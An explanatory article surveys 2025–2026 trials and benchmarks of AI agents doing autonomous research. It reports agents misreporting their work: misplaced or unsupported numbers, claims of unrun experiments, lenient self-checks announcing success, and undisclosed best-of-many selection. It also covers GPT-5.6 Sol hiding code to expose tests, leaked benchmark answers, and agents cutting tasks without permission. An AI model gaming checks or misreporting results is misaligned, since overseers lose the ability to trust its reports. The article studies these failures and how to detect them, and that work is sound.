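A year earlier, engineering had been a much bigger obstacle. In 2025 the research group Lossfunk tried to take four machine-learning ideas from conception to publication with as little human help as possible. Its system used six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude Code for programming and writing. Three of the four projects failed during implementation or evaluation. In one, the plan was to build a new method that searches ahead through possible actions. When training runs timed out, the system simplified the method step by step until only a standard algorithm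 remained. In another case, it still tested a hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless.

In Lossfunk's fourth project, which succeeded, the system handled failure better than the 2026 agents did. It tried to detect jailbreak attempts by checking whether a model gives inconsistent answers to the same prompt. When this failed, the system investigated why. It found that well-aligned models refuse harmful requests in nearly identical words, which the detector counts as a sign of safety, so better alignment makes the detector worse. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, accepted the paper as a borderline case.

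That paper explained its negative result, while the TabPFN paper only reported a series of failures. But people at Lossfunk had chosen the ideas, given the agent extra instructions and toned down exaggerated claims. The change of direction is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent does alone. The project was also the easiest of the four to implement because it required no model training.

The two trials used different systems and questions, but they suggest that the main difficulty has moved from carrying out plans to making good ones. Lossfunk's agents often couldn't build what they had planned, whereas the agents in the 2026 trial could build almost anything they planned.

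### How much can two papers show?

Two questions are a very small sample, and the whole trial had only five runs, including two pilots and a later repeat. The same failures appeared throughout, so bad luck in a single run is unlikely to explain them. But both questions came from empirical machine learning, and agents might do better on research that requires less creativity.

The reviewers were coauthors of the trial, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper misses the point of his team's own. A preference for their own approaches could therefore have lowered the reviewers' scores, but it can't explain all of their criticism, because the AI reviewer had no such preference and raised many of the same objections. The circular measure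 of personality and the inference from six failures to impossibility are flaws whatever approach a reader prefers.

The human authors had spent far more time and computing power on their papers, but the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and stopped with time and money left. Kirgis and colleagues believe that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. The TabPFN agent's extra day partly supports this view. The personas agent used its extra day more boldly, on a nine-hour test of a new method, but the method failed.

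Problems with the harness are harder to rule out. OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team's fix restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files, but each restart erased some of the agent's context. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run. The team doubts that they mattered, because both runs failed in the same way. That is a reasonable argument about the quality of the papers, but two runs on different questions can't show that the restarts didn't affect how well the agents remembered their instructions.

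Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed beforehand thought a limited harness might explain a failure. The team had already revised the harness after the pilot runs. It also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve it. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the underlying problems, a mistake much like the one the research agents made with their experiments.

The team's expectations are another possible source of bias. Some of its core members are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, and trials like this leave a lot to the judgment of the people who run them. The team disclosed these views, recruited collaborators who disagreed, and published the reviews and much of the raw material. The collaborators had thought success was possible, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that an agent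 would write a paper worth at least a weak accept.

### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models. In this setup, the agent reread the instructions at every turn. If it stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the harness sent the agent back to work with the review.

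These changes removed two of the obvious explanations for failure, forgotten instructions and stopping early, but the paper was still poor. The agent again ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and reported a negative result. It did find a real dataset that had changed naturally, which the first agent had used only at the end.

GPT-5.6 Sol also mismanaged its budget. The Opus agents left most of their credit unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and began a larger test of one only when little was left. A harness can keep an agent working until its budget runs out, but the agent still has to choose the right things to spend it on.

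Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, call the findings tentative and plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the trial, so its results describe agents as they were in mid-2026.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why weakness in open-ended work could matter even if agents become extremely fast at everything else. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents speed up a share a of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

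1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If agents do half the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the project finishes about twice as fast. If agents do 90% of the work at that speed, it finishes about nine times as fast. Nobody knows how much of AI research agents could speed up this way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies might make rapid progress by improving measurable scores, without needing much of the kind of research tested in their study.

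### A hundred experiments in ten weeks

Six days is still short for a research project. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent at University College Dublin that ran roughly 100 experiments over about ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin concluded that the rules of the loop shaped the agent's behaviour at least as much as the model's abilities did.

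The agent was designing a vision transformer, a type of neural network, to classify images. Most vision transformers compare different parts of an image, but this one could compare only channels, which are sets of features that the network computes for the whole image. Few published recipes apply to such a design, so the agent couldn't simply copy one.

The agent tested one change at a time and kept only those that improved accuracy, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. It chose the changes, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People set the question, moved the project from one phase to the next and occasionally corrected the instructions. They also spent one or two hours a day watching for breakdowns.

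On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. About four-fifths of that gain came from the first change, which added a common component that the network had lacked.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |
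| The next 21, under new rules | 8 of 21 | 0.19 points |

During the 29 experiments of the plateau, the agent kept proposing plausible adjustments to settings, and few of them helped. It never concluded that more changes of this kind were unlikely to help. People then gave it access to scientific literature, let it make deeper changes to the code and required it to cite a source for each idea or declare the idea its own. With the same model, the share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%.

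Safdar and Saadeldin take this as evidence that the workflow had held the agent back. A rule that keeps only immediate improvements is a form of greedy search, and even a very good researcher would look unadventurous under it. The agent could not develop two designs in parallel, return to an earlier version, or combine two changes that fail separately but might work together.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Several rules changed at once, in one run, and nobody tried a different model under the old rules or gave a person the same problem. The new rules changed the kind of experiment the agent ran much more than the size of the gains. Part of the plateau may also be due to the network's accuracy rather than the agent's behaviour, since a network that is already right about 95% of the time has little room to improve.

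Safdar and Saadeldin attribute some of the caution to the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes for several turns, even when the rules allowed another bold one. It also kept returning to familiar, well-cited papers. Near the end of the project, while working on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, it found a change that raised accuracy by about a quarter of a point. Its next five experiments were variations on that change, and all of them failed. In its notes, the agent repeatedly told itself to switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation on the next turn. The agents in the Princeton-led trial similarly failed to act on the problems diagnosed in their reviews.

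That trial also shows that greedy rules can't be the whole explanation. Its agents were free to explore several directions, abandon a failed one and start again, but they still chose a direction early and kept to it. However, the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments did better when people dropped the prescribed workflow or gave each agent a different starting point. So how people organise the work matters, but giving agents more freedom doesn't ensure that they use it well.

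The Dublin agent also failed to notice when its conclusions no longer applied. On CIFAR-10 it had learned to switch off Mixup, which blends training images, because accuracy rose by 0.68 points without it. It left Mixup off when it moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, but switching it back on there raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent started rechecking such settings only after people told it to.

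Safdar and Saadeldin propose adding three requirements to the agent's research loop. The agent would have to try something new every few experiments, keep several designs in progress at once, and automatically retest its most important findings whenever the dataset or the size of the network changed. They haven't tested these proposals. It is somewhat encouraging, though, that when the agent tried to run training jobs on a shared computer meant only for logging in, they installed a script that blocked the command.

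A script can also enforce a schedule or count the new ideas an agent has tried, but it can't judge whether an idea has had a fair test. The 48-hour exploration rule in the Princeton-led trial depended on that judgment, so the team had to leave it to a subagent. The subagent approved the personas agent's exploration at the first request, after the agent had tried one of its three planned methods.

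## Can an agent's account of its own work be trusted?

A person who leaves an agent to work for days learns what happened mostly from the agent's own report. If the agent reports that an experiment failed, the person can rerun it, but if the agent reports the failed experiment as a success, the person has to search for a failure without knowing whether there is one.

### Why hidden failures cost more

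Suppose an agent delivers 20 analyses that would each take a researcher five hours by hand, and two of them are wrong. If the agent flags those two, the researcher can redo them in ten hours. If it reports all 20 as sound, the researcher has to check every one. At two hours per check, that takes 40 hours, plus ten to redo the two bad ones. The total is 50 hours, half of what the whole job would take by hand. If the only way to check an analysis is to redo it, checking all 20 takes 100 hours, as long as doing the whole job by hand.

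More generally, let r be the time it takes to redo a result, c the time it takes to check one, and q the share of results that are wrong. The average cost per result is then

with open failures: q × r

with hidden failures: c + q × r

As an agent becomes more reliable, the time lost to open failures shrinks towards zero. But a researcher who keeps checking for hidden failures spends just as long on each check, however rarely the agent fails. A fully autonomous agent has nobody checking its results, and it makes sense to stop checking only when an unchecked result wastes less time on average than a check takes. If a check takes two hours and acting on a wrong result wastes 200, the agent would have to be wrong less than about 1% of the time.

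### 135 papers on open questions

The benchmark *Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, tests whether agents' papers match the work behind them. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some follow-ups involve improving a known method. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

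Nine agents attempted all 15. Each received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification listing every condition the new paper had to meet. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it with a prompt to review its work, for up to five rounds.

The researchers graded integrity, completeness and sufficiency separately. Integrity means the paper describes the work truthfully, so its numbers trace back to the logs and its stated method matches the code. Completeness means the agent handed in all the required material. Sufficiency means the work meets the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

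None of the 135 papers was sufficient, so none met all three conditions. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also passed on integrity, which 114 of the papers failed.

| Agent | Integrity, every item passed | Integrity, 90% of items | Completeness, 90% of items | Sufficiency, 90% of items | Average share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 98% |
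| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

A paper could fail on integrity without containing an invented experiment. In one case, the agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its logs showed 320. In another, it claimed ten random seeds but had run nine. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

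Many of the completeness failures involved inadequate records. In 128 papers, the required files or records fell short, for example because the agent had not saved a plan before running the evaluation or had kept no log for each training run. Readers need those records to check a paper, so other failures are harder to find without them. The completeness failures also included 83 papers that missed the scientific targets themselves.

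### Would a gentler standard change the result?

Under the strict grading, one failed item fails the whole paper. Papers had about 18 integrity items on average, so an agent that passes 98% of items would pass all 18 only about 70% of the time (0.98^18), if its failures were independent. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of items and 73% of papers. Its four failed papers are therefore evidence of little more than occasional slips, which may be as small as a miscounted seed.

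The six agents at the bottom of the table failed at least a third of the integrity items on average, so strictness doesn't explain their results. None of their 90 papers passed even under the 90% standard, which usually allows one failure among about 18 items. Under the same standard, 12 of all 135 papers came close to meeting the scientists' bar.

### A contestant as judge

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own. Claude Opus 5, another contestant, drafted the task descriptions and grading criteria, and the scientists then made 112 edits to them.

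To test the judge, the researchers asked the scientists who wrote the original papers to read three anonymous follow-ups, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the follow-ups had achieved what they had asked for, and the judge agreed with every one. They also listed 133 major weaknesses. The criteria covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed on 83% of those covered. On scientific quality and impact, the figures fell to 75% and 64%. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated its method, but the judge had given the paper full marks for engaging with the literature.

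This is good evidence that the papers fell short of what the scientists wanted, but weaker evidence about integrity, because the scientists were not asked about that directly. The comparison also starts from faults the scientists found, so it can reveal faults the judge missed but not faults the judge wrongly reported.

As a partial check, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026, *Beyond fabrication*) had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, and the two judges agreed on 22. Both found far fewer faults in papers by OpenAI's agents than in the others, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably doesn't come from grading its own work generously. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though that difference could be due to chance.

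Even if the number of passes doubled across the whole benchmark, more than two-thirds of the papers would still fail on integrity. But the exact failure rate depends on the judge, and nobody has established which of the two judges agrees more closely with a human expert.

### How agents missed their own mistakes

*Into the Unknown* also reviews the records of 64 runs to find out what went wrong. The runs it lists come from seven of the agents and include none by the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results may not hold for them.

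In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four versions of a quantum algorithm at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every experiment had run, but this script took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported "41/41" experiments complete when four planned ones were missing, and the agent kept relying on that result in later reviews.

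Other checks covered the wrong things. Claude Opus 4.8 declared one paper "verified end to end". It later searched the paper for problems such as compilation errors and leftover placeholders, and reported that every check had passed. About 300 steps later, while reading the finished text instead of searching it for known problems, it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features the paper described. It reported finding nine substantive errors by reading this way. The agent was able to find serious errors, but it had announced success before looking for them properly.

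GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 runs in the sample, produced all six runs without lenient checking. But better checking didn't always lead to better research. On a materials-science problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method missed the target for learning from little data and did worse than the old method on all three additional materials. It had made substantial attempts to improve the method, but then wrote up the shortfall instead of trying a different approach. Agents gave up on a known problem in this way in 34 of the 64 runs, much as the agents in the Princeton-led trial did.

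In 21 runs, the agent reduced the task without permission. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to simulate how fast-moving particles damage a metal. It stopped a batch of 48 simulations because they were slow, and later decided that it had "budget for only ~25-30 cascades total", although nobody had set a time limit. Cutting experiments can be sensible, and agents sometimes recorded the change in their notes, but a person who asked for a particular test has to read those notes to learn that the agent ran a smaller one.

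Even among runs by the same agent, the researchers found no meaningful relation between the length of a run and the share of conditions its paper met. Papers that passed on integrity came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 for those that failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed that this gap disappears after accounting for the agent and the problem, because the slower agents were also the worse ones.

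### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the evidence could be an invention or a mix-up. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to the agent's files. Forty-five were not results, most of them settings such as a chosen threshold. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211, leaving 53 unsupported.

In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the files but referred to something else. Agents reported a standard deviation as an average, a result from one run as the mean of three, and the old method's score as the new method's. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the size of a quantum circuit, but the only matching entry in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though some may have come from earlier papers or from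 calculations the agent didn't save.

The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already approved. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misplaced rather than missing. Two team members labelled the numbers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 that both labelled, after the first labeller had revised four labels to fit the written rules.

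Because of this pattern, a program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. For example, if a paper gives a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, the checker finds 0.87487 in the result files under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores how many words the sentence and the file entry share. It then repeats the search with slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and approves the original only if its score is high enough and higher than the score of every altered number.

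The checker approved 85 of the 211 numbers, and people had judged 78 of those to be supported. But it approves only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper, and most of the numbers it doesn't approve are also supported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Using both would reduce the checking a person has to do but wouldn't eliminate it.

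Across 99 papers, the checker approved 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% of each other agent's. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was only 14%, even though it had done well on integrity. GPT-6 Astra, as judge, had examined only a few important numbers in each paper, and those were usually right. The less prominent numbers may be less dependable.

Differences in how agents label their files could also explain part of the gap between them. The researchers reject this explanation because the checker recognised about half of the supported numbers in the labelled sample for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. But they built that sample so that about 40% of it was approved numbers, which would make the shares look similar anyway.

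### Undisclosed choices in 2025 systems

Nihar Shah's group produced some of the earliest systematic evidence about agents' reports. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory, which is meant to help scientists carry out their ideas, and The AI Scientist-v2. The preprint appeared in September 2025, so the models behind both systems are at least a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

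The researchers invented a task that the models could not have seen in training. A program had to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". In one experiment they reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Nobody can predict a random reversal, so a program that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, well below some of the scores The AI Scientist-v2 reported.

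Neither system looked at the test answers while training. However, both made up datasets and sometimes used only part of the data provided, and they didn't mention doing either in the paper.

The systems also used test scores to choose which experiments to report. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 points. If the luck is independent between variants, the best of the 20 will score almost 73% on average, and a paper that reports only that variant will show an improvement that doesn't exist. In both systems, the fault was in the mechanism that ranked experiments, so a developer could remove it by hiding the test scores until the end.

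Other results were more reassuring. When the systems chose four of 20 datasets for their experiments, they tended to pick those with high published scores or the first few on the list, and didn't favour those on which their own method did well. The systems sometimes replaced the measure of success they had been told to use, but the researchers found no sign that they did so to look better.

Shah later presented the work at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said that the systems had fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The preprint's summary is more cautious and describes undocumented data and biased selection. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the findings deserved to be taken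 seriously, but that such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage. That is a fair defence of a research assistant, but it implies that the system isn't ready to work alone.

Shah said the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". In the preprint, Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect the faults they had identified. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They want journals and conferences to require logs and code for any research that an AI system carried out on its own.

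### Error, overclaiming and deception

A false statement in an agent's paper can have several explanations. The agent may have made an error, such as copying a number from the wrong row. It may have overclaimed by stating more than its evidence supported. Or it may have tried to deceive its readers by stating something that its own information contradicted.

A paper and its files can show that a statement is false, but they rarely show which of these explanations is right. To find out, someone has to read the record of the run and see what information the agent had when it wrote the statement. Claude Fable 5's missing experiments look like an error, because the agent's own check showed every run as complete. In a different run, Claude Opus 4.8 printed a list showing one run of a simple baseline and ten of each other method, then stated that all five methods had ten. It had the correct counts,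 but it had nothing to gain from the false one, because the baseline gives the same answer every time. Overclaiming therefore seems a better description than deception.

The evidence for deception is stronger when an agent appears to know about a practice and leaves it out of the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, that made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the rules. Even this evidence is limited, because a transcript shows what the agent wrote as it worked, which may not be what caused its behaviour.

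Another way to look for deception would be to count how many mistakes make an agent's method look better and how many make it look worse. Careless copying should produce both kinds about equally often, while deception should nearly always make the method look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report this count for the misplaced numbers, but their other results fit carelessness better. GPT-6 Astra, as judge, found that the paper failed to match the code on 52% of the items that tested this, but found values typed in by hand on only 1% of the relevant items. The Princeton-led team found no significant reward hacking in its trial, and some of the 936 agents in the twelve-week trial corrected their own work in public.

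That doesn't rule out deception in other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the better integrity records in *Into the Unknown*, but in METR's tests on automatically scored tasks, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests. An agent's honesty in one kind of work is weak evidence of its honesty in another, especially where cheating would raise a score.

It matters why an agent misreports its results, because different causes need different remedies. Developers could prevent most misplaced numbers by having a program insert results into the paper from labelled files, so that the agent never retypes them. That would do little against an agent that set out to deceive, because the agent also writes the files. This safeguard might not catch the made-up benchmark results in the Kimi Code paper, since the numbers would match files that the agent's own program had produced.

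## Do agents lack research taste?

Research taste is good judgment about what is worth the effort. An agent without it could report every number correctly and still spend a week on a question that nobody needed answered. Some OpenAI researchers say agents lack research taste. Their claim is hard to test as stated, because people use "taste" for several skills and an agent may have only some of them.

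Research taste includes choosing a question and predicting which experiments will produce useful results. A researcher also has to know when the evidence is strong enough to stop, and to recognise an important result, even one the experiment wasn't designed to find.

| Part of taste | In a project on sparse attention | When the researcher finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether cheaper attention deserves weeks of work | Months or years later, if ever |
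| Predicting which experiments will pay off | Which of ten ways of skipping pairs to train first | When the training run ends |
| Knowing when evidence suffices | Whether three failed runs justify dropping the idea | When somebody repeats the work, if anybody does |
| Recognising an important result | Whether an odd score on long documents deserves its own project | When other people build on it |

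### How much a bad guess costs

Research taste matters little when experiments are quick. In Karpathy's autoresearch, one experiment in 35 helped. Each took five minutes, so the agent found an improvement about every three hours. An agent whose guesses were right twice as often would save an hour and a half per improvement, but it would save four months if each experiment took a week.

In general,

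average cost of a success = cost of one experiment / share of experiments that succeed

so doubling an agent's success rate is worth as much as halving the price of its experiments. Some experiments can't be made much cheaper, such as a full-size training run or a clinical trial, and there taste is worth the most.

AI companies may be moving in that direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. When agents write the code at almost no cost, choosing which experiments get the compute becomes a larger part of the remaining work.

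### Predicting which experiments will pay off

This is the easiest part of taste to test, because the answer arrives soonest. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure it as a saving in compute. They give a model a fixed research problem. The model designs an experiment, reads the outcome and designs the next one. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, implements the experiments, so a model can't do well merely by being a good programmer. The measure is

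experimental taste = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

for the same score. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and took the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. The best models' figure doubled every 14 months until December 2025, a rate of 1.8-fold a year, and has doubled about every three months since, a rate of 16-fold a year. The recent estimate is rough because it covers less than a year and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5 months, but even doubling every five months would be much faster than before.

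In other tests, models predict results without running any experiments. The *rTaste* benchmark paper (2026) cites studies in which models predicted which of two programs would score higher, or predicted an experiment's numerical result from its description. In the natural sciences, Scale Labs' *SciPredict* found that leading models were about as accurate as human experts but could not identify which of their predictions were reliable.

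That weakness removes much of the benefit. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the results of 70 of 100 planned experiments. If it could identify 50 predictions that were almost certainly right, it could skip those experiments and run the other 50. Otherwise, each experiment it skips carries a 30% risk of a wrong conclusion.

In all these tests, someone else has chosen what to study, so a model could do very well on TasteVal and still be unable to identify which problems are worth a researcher's time.

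### Proposing what to study next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that decision in *IdeaTaste* by comparing models with whole research communities. They gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers people in those areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at stating the same ideas. Together, their proposals could be as varied in what they cited as the human papers, and they took up the same tasks and methods. But they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches people pursued.

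Failing to match people isn't necessarily a fault, because a field can follow fashion and a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models probably hadn't found good ideas that people had overlooked. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because ideas that fail often never become papers, while the AI proposals hadn't been filtered in this way.

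Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that current AI systems in the natural sciences rely on people to decide which problem to solve. In their example of solid battery electrolytes, an AI system can generate candidate materials with almost any property a person specifies, but someone must first decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is currently holding batteries back.

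Bisht and colleagues also worry that AI leads people to choose worse research problems by drawing them towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.6%. This correlation can't show that AI caused the narrowing. They accept that agents can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof assistant checks results within seconds.

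### What 936 agents chose

The trial with 936 agents is the broadest evidence of what agents study when people leave most of the choice to them. It ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints, and *A Society of AI Scientists* is the preprint about it. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the work, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, according to Maier. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

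Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the average scores out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
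| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first of the 35 laboratories, whose agents followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. So the high marks for rigour probably reflect that laboratory's procedure more than agents in general.

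The human papers and the agents' studies differed much more in what they contributed than the 0.4-point gap in novelty suggests. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier's account shows that this count covers only the agents' largest research thread, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without destroying what it already knows. In that comparison, 76% of human papers also offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of agent studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test setup they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

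The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage. The 166 human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour new methods, while the 125 agent studies had not gone through any comparable selection. The trial also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, so an agent had less reason than a human author to keep going until something worked. A fairer sample of human work would probably narrow the gap, though 20% would still be low.

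Small budgets could also explain some of the agents' caution. The preprint reports that agents without human direction clustered around small models and minor variants of existing benchmarks, but small models may have been all they could afford. The trial covered only computational research. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that the laboratories themselves supplied the information on how much people had intervened.

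Only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. This may reflect honest reporting, which journals have long discouraged among human researchers, or it may mean that the agents were poor at choosing hypotheses. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which, because nobody knows how often human researchers' hypotheses fail before they reach a journal.

### Knowing when the evidence is enough

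In the final week of the trial, one laboratory's agents founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65. The referees who read only the text could barely tell sound work from flawed work. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. If half of all drafts were flawed, an objection from such a referee would raise the probability that a draft was flawed only from 50% to 52%.

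Reading the code worked much better. When the account that paid for the referees ran out of credit, the agent acting as editor opened the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between code and claims in every one. One program that was supposed to check answers looked them up in the answer key instead. Another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

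A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The criticisms were therefore useful leads, especially the major ones, but somebody had to run the code to find out which were right.

The agents in the trial did worst at working out what their numbers meant. Running the code can show whether a number is correct, but not how to interpret it. Of 552 abstracts that reported finding no effect, 68% presented the result as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new training method adds one point of accuracy, and chance typically moves a single run by one point. An agent that compares three runs of the new method with three of the old will miss the improvement more than three times out of four. If it then concludes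 that the method doesn't work, it drops a good idea. The TabPFN agent in the Princeton-led trial similarly inferred from a few failed signals that none could work.

Agents can also read too much into a striking result. At one point in the 936-agent trial, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected a fault before believing it was a discovery. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite failure, in which language models extended known results step by step but missed anomalies that should have made them give up their hypothesis.

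### Can AI judges recognise a new idea?

The novelty scores in the 936-agent trial came from language models, which have a poor record as judges. The trial's researchers tested 21 setups in which a model judged papers from the text alone, and all of them failed a simple check that used papers with their words scrambled. The Gemini models in the blind comparison also read only the text.

Scientists' ratings are a useful check on such judges. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to take part. Language models generated hypotheses from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 scientists rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true the hypotheses were, and whether they would want to pursue them.

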